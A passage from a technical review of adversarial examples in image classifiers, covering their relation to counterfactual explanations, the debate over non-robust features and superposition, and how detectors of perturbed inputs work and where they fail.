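Wachter and colleagues noticed the overlap between adversarial attacks and explanations, and suggested two differences. Attacks usually make tiny changes to many inputs, while a good explanation changes only a few. Adversarial images also do not describe a "possible world", as a higher income does. Browne and Swift reject both suggestions. Other researchers have fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, and knowing which pixel changed doesn't help anyone understand the error. Adversarial images have also fooled classifiers after being printed and photographed, so they can exist in the world.

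The linear classifier example supports Browne and Swift on the first point. Instead of changing every pixel slightly, the attacker could blacken 61 white pixels that have positive weights. This would lower the score by 0.61, just enough to change the classification from cat to dog. A person could see the black specks and read a list of all 61 pixels without learning what they have to do with dogs.

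### Does it matter what the inputs mean?

Browne and Swift attribute the difficulty to semantics, the relation between a representation and what it stands for. Income means something to a loan applicant and the bank, while the redness of one pixel means nothing to anyone. Features that people would consider relevant, such as whiskers or windows, are spread over many pixels in no fixed arrangement. On this view, a counterfactual that names race or age also explains a loan refusal, even though it gives the applicant grounds to reject the decision. Browne and Swift suggest looking for meaning inside the network. If one unit reliably responded to hubcaps, we could explain that the network would have labeled the picture "car" instead of "building" if that unit's activation had been higher.

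This fits the contrast between the loan and the photograph, but inputs can also have meaning as a group. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) reproduces counterfactuals for handwritten digits which suggest that a network relies on the line at the lower left to tell a six from a five. The inputs are pixels, but the changed pixels form a stroke, so a person can say what changed and why it matters.

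Text is a harder test, because every word has a meaning. *Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Examples on Explainable Machine Learning* (Devabhakthini, Parida and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a review that praises something for offering a "rare combination of entertainment and education". Replacing "offers" with "prescribes" and "rare" with "sparse" changed a classifier's label from positive to negative, with 100% confidence both times. The change is easy to state, and it suggests the classifier may treat "sparse" as a complaint. But it doesn't show why two near-synonyms should outweigh everything else in the review. So a change that people can name is necessary for an explanation but not sufficient. In the loan case, people supply the reason themselves, because they already know why a bank cares about income.

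### Does it matter whether the new label is right?

Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples, which must by definition be misclassified, from counterfactuals, which may be labeled correctly or incorrectly. If a classifier of handwritten digits were perfect, the nearest image to a given 3 that it labels 9 would be a real 9 that resembles the 3. The classifier would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two concepts cannot be equivalent.

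Another, smaller difference, according to Freiesleben, is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input, while an attack only needs to be close enough. Suppose a woman would get a loan if she earned €5,000 more. The application would also succeed with both the higher salary and the gender changed to male, but giving that as the explanation would wrongly suggest that gender made a difference.

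The distance condition does little to help explain image classifications. In the linear example, the closest image classified as "dog" changes each pixel by just over 0.006 instead of 0.01, and that change is no easier to understand.

The true label separates the standard cases. A bank is right to change its answer for an applicant with a higher salary and one fewer loan, because she is a better risk. A new label for a perturbed panda is wrong because the image still shows a panda. Freiesleben also imagines an applicant who gets the loan by claiming to have two more pets than she has. This is plainly an attack, but checking whether the changed feature is meaningful would not reveal it, since the number of pets is as meaningful as income.

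But the true label doesn't determine whether a change explains anything. If two more pets would have secured the loan, the applicant and the bank's engineers can learn something important about the classifier from that. Suppose instead that the picture in the linear example showed a dog that the classifier had mistaken for a cat. The same 10,000 tiny changes would now produce the right label, so they would no longer count as an attack under Freiesleben's definition, but they would explain as little as before.

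| Change to the input | New label | Attack under Freiesleben's definition? | Helps a person understand the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher salary, one loan fewer | Right | No | Yes |
| Two extra pets | Wrong | Yes | Yes, by exposing a flaw |
| 10,000 tiny changes to a picture of a cat | Wrong | Yes | No |
| The same changes to a dog mistaken for a cat | Right | No | No |

The two answers therefore address different questions. The true label determines whether the classifier made a mistake, but a person's ability to follow what happened depends on what the change means. Under Freiesleben's definitions, a counterfactual is an explanation only when someone presents it in a form that people can understand, so the definitions are compatible with both answers.

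Using the true label is also difficult in practice. Browne and Swift note that when a bank's system decides who gets a loan, there is no independent truth to compare the decision with. Freiesleben accepts that true labels may be expensive or unknown, and suggests asking instead whether the change affects something that causes the outcome. Owning a pet, for example, doesn't cause people to repay loans. But Freiesleben doubts that causal language is right for pixels.

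Freiesleben considers it promising to measure distance in terms of objects and their parts. The nearest "dog" to a picture of a cat might then have a longer snout. But Freiesleben also gives two reasons for doubt. The features inside networks often respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Adversarial pairs also look almost identical, so any measure that agreed with human judgment would count them as close, and the search would keep finding them. Freiesleben suspects that the distance measure is only part of the problem, and that the networks have not learned the concepts people use to tell objects apart.

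## Is adversarial noise an anomaly or a pattern the network has learned?

Calling a perturbed input an anomaly assumes that ordinary photographs contain nothing like the perturbation, and that the network's response to it is a malfunction unrelated to how it classifies those photographs. If so, a filter that removed perturbed inputs would also remove the behavior that nobody can explain. But a network might respond to a perturbation because similar patterns in real photographs helped it learn the right labels. In that case, it uses those patterns on clean inputs too, and filtering out perturbed inputs doesn't change that.

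### Useful patterns that people cannot see

The best-known case for the second view comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. Take a classifier with two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. After shifting each feature f so that its average is zero, they call it useful if

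average of y · f(x) over real data > 0

which means that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. A feature is robustly useful if this average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the most damaging change within the budget to every input. A non-robust feature is useful on clean data but fails the second test.

Suppose a certain group of pixels is 0.005 brighter than average in pictures of cats and 0.005 darker than average in pictures of dogs. No person would notice, but a classifier could label every picture correctly by checking those pixels. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.01 can turn +0.005 into −0.005, making the pixels indicate the wrong animal. Changes that small can't alter the length of a snout. But ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it doesn't push a network to rely on the snout rather than the pixels.

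### The relabeled training set

To find out whether real data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from which a network could learn the right answers only through non-robust features. They started with an ordinary network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For each training image, they

1. chose a target class,
2. used projected gradient descent to find a perturbation, with an L2 distance of at most 0.5, that pushed the network toward the target class, and
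3. saved the perturbed image with the target class as its label.

To a person, the result looks like a collection of ordinary photographs with the wrong labels, such as a cat labeled "deer". Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network from scratch on this collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. If the perturbations had been specific to the first network, the new one should have scored about 10%, the rate for guessing.

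They made two versions of the training set. One used random target classes. The other always used the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every deer "dog". The second version is the harder test, because a network that learned from visible shapes would label real cats "deer". They repeated both experiments on a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "bird".

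| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-subset test images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network trained on next-class labels never saw a correctly labeled picture, yet it classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. It gave the next-class answer, which it would have learned from the visible shapes, for only 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues instead made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, a network trained on the resulting pictures classified only 5.8% of the test images correctly and gave the next-class answer for 65.5%. So the first result depends on what the perturbations contain, not merely on training with wrong labels.

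In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to make a training set in which only robust features were useful. They took random training images and altered each one until an adversarially trained network represented it in nearly the same way as another image, then gave it that image's label. A network trained in the ordinary way on the altered images correctly classified 85.4% of clean test images and 48.2% of images perturbed by an L2 distance of up to 0.25. The figures for ordinary training on the original images were 95.3% and 4.5%. Changing only the training data had made the network much less vulnerable to perturbations, but also less accurate on clean images.

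Ilyas and colleagues also concluded that as long as models rely on non-robust features, nobody can expect explanations that are "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". Methods that make explanations look tidier may hide features the network uses. On this view, people who want explanations that are both faithful and understandable have to change how the network is trained.

That conclusion goes further than the experiments, which measured accuracy and did not test any explanations. The mathematical definition also doesn't require a non-robust feature to be incomprehensible. For example, a fine texture might be easy to reverse but still be something people can name. But a network did learn to recognize animals from the perturbations in the relabeled images, which look like noise to people.

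### Some adversarial examples are only bugs

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published comments on the paper and a reply from the same team, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). Preetum Nakkiran's comment, "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", described perturbations that fool one network but not others. Networks trained on these examples learned nothing that helped them classify ordinary images.

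Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. With standard perturbations, they obtained an accuracy of 62.0% for random targets, close to the original result, and 33.4% for next-class targets, somewhat below the original. To reproduce Nakkiran's result, they searched for perturbations that pushed one network toward the target class while a group of similarly trained networks kept the original label. Accuracy then fell to 11.3% and 7.8% respectively, about the level of guessing.

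Engstrom and colleagues accepted that such bugs exist and said they had never meant to rule them out. They claimed that useful non-robust features are at least partly responsible for adversarial examples, so fixing every bug would not make them disappear. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for this claim. If different networks learn similar non-robust features, then perturbations that use those features should transfer, and a new network should learn nothing from perturbations that don't.

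Gabriel Goh raised the possibility of leakage, in which the perturbations carry traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Assigning labels at random removes the feature's correlation with the label, but a perturbation that shifts the feature by 0.1 toward each new label restores a weak correlation, which a network could learn from. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that this can happen with random targets. Leakage can't explain the result with next-class targets, because a shift of 0.1 is far too small to reverse a feature that still strongly indicates the original class.

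Eric Wallace raised a stronger objection. He showed that networks can learn from another model's mistakes in many settings, and suggested that the second network had in effect copied the first. For example, if a moderately accurate model associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog", and a new model trained on that label can learn the same association. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restated their own hypothesis, because the second network would have failed its test on real photographs if the copied features didn't work on them. This reply supports the claim that the features are useful, but it doesn't settle whether they belong to the photographs or to the way that networks process them.

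Crawford and colleagues also estimated how common bugs are. They attacked one network and checked whether four others, identical except for their random starting points, also responded to the perturbation. If the four hardly reacted, the attack had probably exploited a quirk of the first. When perturbations were limited to an L-infinity norm of 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell below the researchers' loosest cutoff for a bug. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. This measure depends on separately trained networks learning the same features, and Crawford and colleagues expect no sharp line between bugs and features.

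*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. According to *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), they were much worse than robust features in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels. They may therefore be shortcuts specific to predicting labels, but the classifiers that a filter is supposed to protect perform that same task.

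### Medical images

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) ran the random-target experiment on five collections of medical images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. A shortcut in these images may matter more to a hospital than one in CIFAR-10. Networks trained only on the wrongly labeled images scored well above chance on all five collections. Their accuracy was 59% on tissue samples, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%.

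These results show that the features are available, but not that an ordinary network uses them when it can also use visible anatomy. To test this, Mouton and colleagues compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on clean tissue images and from 82.9% to 72.6% on clean retinal scans, most likely because the ordinary networks had been using non-robust features to get some of these images right. This evidence is indirect, because adversarial training may also make a network worse in other ways.

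When Mouton and colleagues blurred the test images, added noise or changed the contrast, the adversarially trained network became more accurate than the ordinary one on four of the five collections. On retinal scans, it was right 60.9% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the ordinary network. The hidden patterns improve accuracy when images resemble the training data but can cause errors when they don't, even without an attacker. Mouton and colleagues don't recommend for or against using these patterns in general, and leave open whether clinicians would prefer the more accurate network or the more understandable one.

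### Lens flares and other artifacts

The debate so far has treated non-robust features as either real patterns in the world or noise. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) proposes that some of them are instead artifacts, which are regular patterns that arise from the interaction between the world and the instrument that records or processes it.

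Buckner's main example is lens flare. A flare in a photograph indicates where a light source is and how bright it is. But nothing in the scene looks like the flare, whose appearance depends as much on the lens as on the light. People don't mistake it for an object in the scene because they know what causes it.

Another example comes from Buckner's cycling route in Germany. Sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest regularly brought on a migraine aura, a jagged disturbance that spreads across the field of vision. Buckner had these migraines nowhere else in Germany, so the aura was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day. Still, nobody would call the aura a feature of the forest, because medicine that stopped it would not change the trees.

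Ilyas and colleagues found that non-robust features predict the right label in new photographs. These features could do so without corresponding to anything in an animal. This would also fit Wallace's observation that networks can transfer learned behavior to one another.

Buckner argues that getting rid of such features could be a mistake. Some patterns that people can't perceive are real. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of color receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most humans. Networks may have a similar advantage in science. When AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, first entered the field's main competition, it beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that such success may depend on patterns spread along the whole protein chain that resemble non-robust features. If so, discarding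 those patterns because people can't understand them would make the predictions worse.

Keeping artifacts also has a drawback, because people who don't know where an artifact comes from can draw false conclusions from it. For example, someone might mistake a lens flare in a science fiction film for a weapon being fired. Whether a pattern counts as an artifact also depends on the purpose, since the film's director may have wanted the flares.

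Buckner suggests several ways to find out what a feature is. Researchers could work out which network designs produce which features, check whether quite different methods find the same feature, and test whether acting on the feature changes the thing it is supposed to describe. The evidence on whether different methods find the same features is mixed. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks of several designs could learn from the same perturbations, which is evidence against the features being a quirk of one design. But all of those networks learned from labels, and we would expect the poor results in self-supervised learning if the features were artifacts of training with labels.

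### More features than dimensions

A more recent account locates the weakness in how networks store what they have learned. A layer with n units produces n numbers, which define a point in n-dimensional space, and many researchers think of each feature as a direction in that space. Only n directions can all be at right angles to one another. A network that stores more than n features must therefore let some of them overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Reading off one feature then picks up a little of the others:

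reading of feature j = aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ) over all other features i

Here aᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, vᵢ is its direction, and vᵢ · vⱼ measures how much the directions of features i and j overlap. The sum, called interference, is usually small because an ordinary input activates few features at once.

Suppose feature j overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 other features. A normal picture that fully activates five of them adds 5 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.25 to the reading for feature j, and the network can learn to ignore anything below 0.5. An attacker who activates all 200 by only 0.1 adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1, the same reading as if feature j were fully present. The 200 features need not be related to feature j, which might be why perturbations look like noise.

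Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were made rarer, the networks packed in more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the packing. Gorton and Lewis also suggest that a new network can learn from the perturbations in the relabeling experiment because they contain interfering combinations of useful features.

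Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis relied on indirect evidence from ResNet18, a common image classifier. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to break a layer's activity down into many rarely active features. In the last stage of ResNet18, a clean image activated 126 of these features on average. An image attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351, but one attacked with the single-step fast gradient sign method activated only 128.

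Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack on a small linear network from the directions it assigns to its classes. To turn class j into class k, the attacker should change the evidence for each class i in proportion to

vᵢ · (vₖ − vⱼ)

Perturbations found by projected gradient descent matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0. The account also explained why some attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on uncorrelated features arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data forced nearly identical arrangements, 98% transferred. In a network with as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

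The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues passed the ten CIFAR-10 classes through a two-dimensional layer, and the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that giving a network one dimension per class also increases its capacity, so nobody knows whether reducing overlap at a fixed size would make the network more robust without making it worse at its task. Studies of adversarial training have also estimated the number of features with different proxies and found different trends.

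Superposition and non-robust features may be parts of one explanation. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. With adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer to pack in. But the design made this outcome likely, because the attacker's budget was roughly 1 and no weak feature could exceed 0.2, so an attack could easily overwhelm every one of them. Stevinson and colleagues instead hold that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with.

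### What each account predicts for a filter

If perturbations exploited only bugs, a filter could deliver most of the proposed benefit. The network's decisions on clean inputs would not depend on the bugs, so explanations of those decisions could leave them out. Bugs also seem fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes, 86% of the non-transferable examples returned to their original label, compared with under 5% of standard ones. But bugs accounted for only a tiny share of the successful attacks at the larger perturbation budgets.

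The non-robust feature account is much less favorable to filtering. On this account, a cat image perturbed so that the network classifies it as a deer contains patterns that also occur in photographs of real deer. The visible cat and the invisible deer pattern are each normal, and only their combination is unusual. A detector might flag that combination, but it would find no such mismatch in a photograph of a real deer, and the network would still use the invisible pattern to classify that photograph.

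Suppose a linear classifier scores a clean picture of a cat at +0.6, with +0.2 coming from whiskers and ears and +0.4 from patterns that nobody can see. An explanation based only on the whiskers and ears is easy to understand but omits two-thirds of the score, while one that covers the whole score is faithful but mostly meaningless to a person. The filter doesn't change either explanation, because it correctly accepts the picture.

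The simpler explanation is defensible for this picture, since the whiskers and ears alone would have been enough: +0.2 still means "cat". It fails when the visible features alone would have given a different answer. The drop of more than 12 percentage points on tissue images suggests that such cases are common in at least some medical data.

If non-robust features are artifacts, a filter may catch those that someone has deliberately caused by altering an input, but it will pass those that the network's own processing produces from ordinary inputs. The filter therefore avoids the loss of useful patterns that Buckner warns of. However, a doctor looking at an accepted scan still can't tell whether the network responded to the tissue or to an artifact.

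Filtering is more promising if adversarial attacks exploit superposition. Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks that exploit interference to activate features in combinations that natural data don't produce. The jump from 126 to 351 active features fits this, although the single-step attack left almost no such trace. Interference should be small on clean inputs, so a list of the few active features might almost fully explain a decision. Filtering out perturbed inputs would then remove the cases where such a list is most misleading. Someone would still have to separate the network's overlapping features and find out whether they mean anything to people.

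## How do detectors tell perturbed inputs from clean ones?

A perturbation that people can't see may still leave a measurable trace. Most detectors measure it in the pixels or in the activations that the network computes from them, though some use explanations of the decision. The main designs date from 2017 and 2018. Their published results are mostly for fixed attacks, which don't adapt to the detector, and attackers who know about a detector often do much better.

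### A second network that learns from attacks

The most direct approach treats detection as another classification task. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to one layer of an existing classifier. They

1. trained the classifier in the ordinary way,
2. made an adversarial version of every training image,
3. froze the classifier, so that further training could not change it, and
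4. trained the detector to distinguish clean images from perturbed ones by the activations they produced at the chosen layer.

The detector outputs a suspicion score between 0 and 1, which Metzen and colleagues interpret as the probability that the input is adversarial. The natural threshold is 0.5.

The test set contained equal numbers of clean and perturbed CIFAR-10 images, so guessing would be right half the time. The detector was right more than 90% of the time for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 10%, and more than 80% of the time for every attack that reduced it below 30%. Larger perturbations generally caused more classification errors but were also easier to detect.

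On ten ImageNet classes, the detector was at least 85% accurate for all attacks but one, for which it did no better than chance. A detector trained on a stronger version of that attack recognized the weaker version with 78% accuracy, so the weaker version was detectable and the first detector had failed to learn the pattern. A poor result for one detector therefore doesn't show that a perturbation is undetectable.

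Metzen and colleagues infer from their results that these attacks generate perturbations in a fairly regular way. Many different perturbations would work, and if an attack produced them irregularly, a small network could not learn to recognize them in new images.

### Statistics of pixels and layers

Some attacks are conspicuous enough to detect with a simple count. One attack on handwritten digits turns a few dark pixels white, which leaves specks around the digit. A clean digit usually forms a single connected white region. In *When Not to Classify*, Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) used the number of separate white regions as a suspicion score and obtained an AUC of 0.97. But this score would miss a faint change spread over the whole image, which creates no new white regions.

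Li and Li (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, looked for subtler traces inside the network. They began with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Along the two main directions, the activations of adversarial images lay among those of clean ones. But in directions where clean images hardly vary, some adversarial images lay five or ten standard deviations from the average. A classifier that used these directions separated the two with 99% accuracy. Li and Li abandoned it because these directions contribute almost nothing to the network's decision, so an attacker who knew about the detector could easily remove the trace.

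Their final detector uses the network's convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a new image showing how strongly it responded at each place. For each filter, the detector records the lowest and highest responses, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and a measure based on principal components. A series of simple classifiers then examines these statistics, one layer at a time. An image classified as clean at any stage passes without further checks, so the detector flags only images classified as perturbed at every stage.

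Li and Li chose thresholds meant to keep 97% of the attacks for one network and 98% for another. Small losses accumulate across stages, so if each of five stages keeps 97% of the attacks, only about 86% remain at the end. Against the attack that Szegedy and colleagues introduced, the detector was 90.7% accurate on VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, and 83.4% accurate on the older and shallower AlexNet.

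Li and Li also found that adversarial images differ from clean ones in their logits. Clean images had, on average, about one class with a logit above 20, while only about one adversarial image in a hundred had any such class. The softmax probabilities don't show this difference because they depend only on the gaps between logits. Two classes with logits of 22 and 15 get the same probabilities as two with logits of 12 and 5. An attack can therefore produce high confidence even when every logit is low.

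### Distance in the hidden layers

A detector can also learn what clean activations look like and flag anything too far from them. The best-known score of this kind comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They assume that the activations of each class form a cloud around an average, and that all the clouds have the same shape. With the sign reversed, so that a high score is suspicious, their formula is

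s(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (a(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a(x) − μ_c)

Here a(x) is the list of activations for input x, μ_c is the average list for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the activations vary and how they vary together. The expression is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Unlike ordinary distance, it gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean images vary little.

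Suppose a layer has only two units, whose activations vary independently. For cats the averages are 2 and 2, and for dogs they are 8 and 2. The first unit has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 0.5, so their variances are 4 and 0.25. The squared distance to a class is then

(difference in unit 1)² / 4 + (difference in unit 2)² / 0.25

A clean picture of a dog produces activations of 11 and 2.5. Its squared distance to the dog average is 3²/4 + 0.5²/0.25 = 3.25. An adversarial picture that the network also labels "dog" produces activations of 7 and 4. Its squared distance is 1²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 16.25 to the dog average and 5²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 22.25 to the cat average. Its score is the smaller distance, 16.25.

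If the clouds follow a normal distribution, about 5% of clean pictures lie at a squared distance of more than 5.99 from their own class average, so a threshold of 5.99 gives a false-positive rate of at most about 5%. The clean dog passes, but the adversarial picture is well above the threshold, at a distance that only about 3 in 10,000 clean pictures would exceed. Measured by ordinary distance, the clean picture is farther from the dog average (3.04) than the adversarial one (2.24).

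Lee and colleagues' full method computes this score at several layers and takes a weighted sum. It also changes each input slightly to lower its suspicion score, which tends to separate clean inputs from abnormal ones. The method reached an AUC of 0.958 with one network and 0.873 with another against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10.

### Too much like another class

Lee and colleagues' score measures the distance to the closest class, whichever label the network gives. Suppose a picture produces activations of 2 and 2 in an early layer, but later layers turn them into the label "dog". The score is zero because these activations equal the cat average. The squared distance from the dog average is 6²/4 = 9, which is above the threshold.

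Miller and colleagues built their main detector on the idea that a perturbed cat image labeled "dog" should look too unlike a dog and too much like a cat. Checking an image only against its predicted class can fail badly. They report that under an earlier density model, images perturbed with the Carlini-Wagner attack looked more typical than the originals 80% of the time.

In its basic form, the detector of Miller and colleagues works as follows:

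1. It takes the class that the network predicts, such as "dog".
2. It uses a density model of clean activations to find the most likely other class, such as "cat".
3. It works out the probabilities of these two classes from the density model (P) and from the network's own output (Q).
4. It measures the disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over the two classes.

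If the network assigns probabilities of 0.99 to "dog" and 0.01 to "cat" but the density model assigns 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.99) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.01), or about 3.2. If the density model instead assigns 0.98 and 0.02, the score is about 0.004.

The detector's best version models pairs of units instead of the whole layer, so that hundreds of normal activations don't mask a few odd ones. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, it had an AUC of 0.911 and caught 81% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 12%.

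### Does the answer survive rounding or blurring?

Li and Li noticed that blurring often undoes an attack. They took the adversarial images they had detected and replaced each pixel with the average of the three-by-three square around it. This returned the correct label to the network's top five answers for 73.0% of the images, up from almost none, compared with 86.5% for the unaltered originals. Blurring used alone is a form of purification, but a detector can instead compare the network's answers before and after blurring.

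Xu, Evans and Qi introduced feature squeezing in *Feature Squeezing* (2017). It compares a model's prediction for an image with its predictions for simplified copies. One kind of copy has fewer shades of each color, and another has smoother transitions between neighboring pixels. The suspicion score is the sum of the absolute changes in the predicted probabilities. If they go from 0.95 cat and 0.05 dog to 0.10 cat and 0.90 dog, the score is 1.70. If they go only to 0.92 cat and 0.08 dog, the score is 0.06. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) describes a simpler variant by Liang and colleagues that flags an input only if the label changes.

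Xu and colleagues combined several kinds of altered copies of each input in one detector and tested it against eleven fixed attacks. At a false-positive rate of about 5%, it caught 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Rounding removes some changes but enlarges others. With 16 evenly spaced shades, neighboring shades are about 0.067 apart. If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.40 to 0.41, rounding returns it to 0.40. But if the attacker raises a pixel from 0.43 to 0.44, the original value rounds down to 0.40 and the new one rounds up to 0.467, so a change of 0.01 becomes 0.067. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* warns that a badly designed squeezer can enlarge a perturbation.

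In the earlier linear classifier with 10,000 pixels, these two effects would cancel out if the pixel values were spread evenly. About 15% of the pixels would cross a rounding border, and each would move nearly seven times as far as the attacker intended. The score would still fall by about 1, so the classifier would give the rounded copy the same wrong label, and comparing the two would not reveal the attack. But most pixels in a handwritten digit are nearly black or nearly white, and rounding them to two shades erases even a change of 0.25, which may partly explain the better result on MNIST.

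The best squeezer also depends on the attack. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Xu and colleagues found that reducing the number of shades works well against small changes to many pixels but less well against large changes to a few. Smoothing works against those. For example, replacing each pixel with the median of its neighborhood would erase most isolated black specks like those that changed the classification from cat to dog in the linear example.

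### Clean data or examples of attacks?

Some of these detectors learn only from clean inputs and treat a perturbation as an anomaly. Others learn what known attacks look like. The results in the table come from different networks, attacks and measures, so they can't be used to rank the designs.

| Detector | What raises the score | Needs examples of attacks? | Result against fixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
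| Metzen and colleagues | Activations like those of known attacks | Yes | Over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attack cuts the classifier's accuracy below 10% |
| Li and Li | Filter statistics like those of known attacks | Yes | 90.7% accuracy on ImageNet images with VGG-16 |
| Lee and colleagues | Distance from every class | Not for the distance, but yes for weighting the layers | AUC of 0.958 on CIFAR-10 |
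| Miller and colleagues | Resemblance to a class other than the predicted one | No | AUC of 0.911 on CIFAR-10 |
| Xu and colleagues | Changed prediction after squeezing | Not for the score | 85% caught on CIFAR-10 at about 5% false positives |

Detectors trained on known attacks may fail on attacks they have not seen. On CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues found that a detector trained on an attack with many small steps also recognized the one-step fast gradient sign method, but not the reverse. Detectors trained on small perturbations worked reasonably well on large ones, but training on large perturbations didn't prepare a detector for small ones.

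Lee and colleagues tested their method with layer weights fitted only to fast gradient examples. Its AUC fell only slightly for the Carlini-Wagner attack, from 0.958 to 0.939, but fell from 0.916 to 0.781 for DeepFool, an attack that moves an image just across the nearest decision boundary. The same comparison included an older method that combined a density score with the network's confidence. For an attack that takes many small steps, its AUC fell from 0.823 to 0.162, which is far worse than guessing.

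A detector trained only on clean data can't overfit to one attack, but it still depends on its designers' assumptions about what every attack will disturb. Miller and colleagues' detector needed no examples of attacks, but the versions that modeled a whole layer did less well on the digit attack that leaves white specks, because only a few activations may be unusual then. They developed the version based on pairs of units partly in response to this result.

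### Why detectors of unfamiliar inputs miss adversarial ones

Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to flag inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Designers often expect the same detectors to catch adversarial examples. Lee and colleagues reported success at both tasks, with an AUC of 0.991 for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

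More recent tests are much less encouraging. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues tested 16 out-of-distribution detectors on adversarial images and judged all of them inadequate (*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, 2024). SCALE, the newest of the 16, had an AUC of 0.345 against projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10 and 0.002 on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier.

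Lorenz and colleagues point out that adversarial examples have the same meaning as the training data, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar content will miss them.

This explains why a detector might do no better than guessing, but not why so many did worse. The likely reason is that many of these detectors treat a weak response from the network as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Projected gradient descent keeps pushing after the label has changed, so the network may respond more strongly to the perturbed image than to a clean one. Results for the simplest detector in the comparison, which flags inputs with a low top softmax probability, fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.44 against projected gradient descent but 0.87 against DeepFool, which stops just past the decision boundary and so leaves the network with low confidence.

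Different attacks can shift confidence in opposite directions, so a defender can't just flag high confidence instead. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the same detector had an AUC of 0.04 against projected gradient descent and 0.61 against DeepFool. Reversing the score would raise the first figure to 0.96 but lower the second to 0.39. The weak logits that Li and Li found fit this pattern, since they came from an attack that searches for a very small perturbation.

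Only two detectors, both based on Mahalanobis distance, worked even partly on ImageNet, and how well they worked depended on the attack. Lee and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.9995 against projected gradient descent, but 0.53 against the fast gradient sign method and 0.49 against DeepFool.

### Testing a batch instead of a single input

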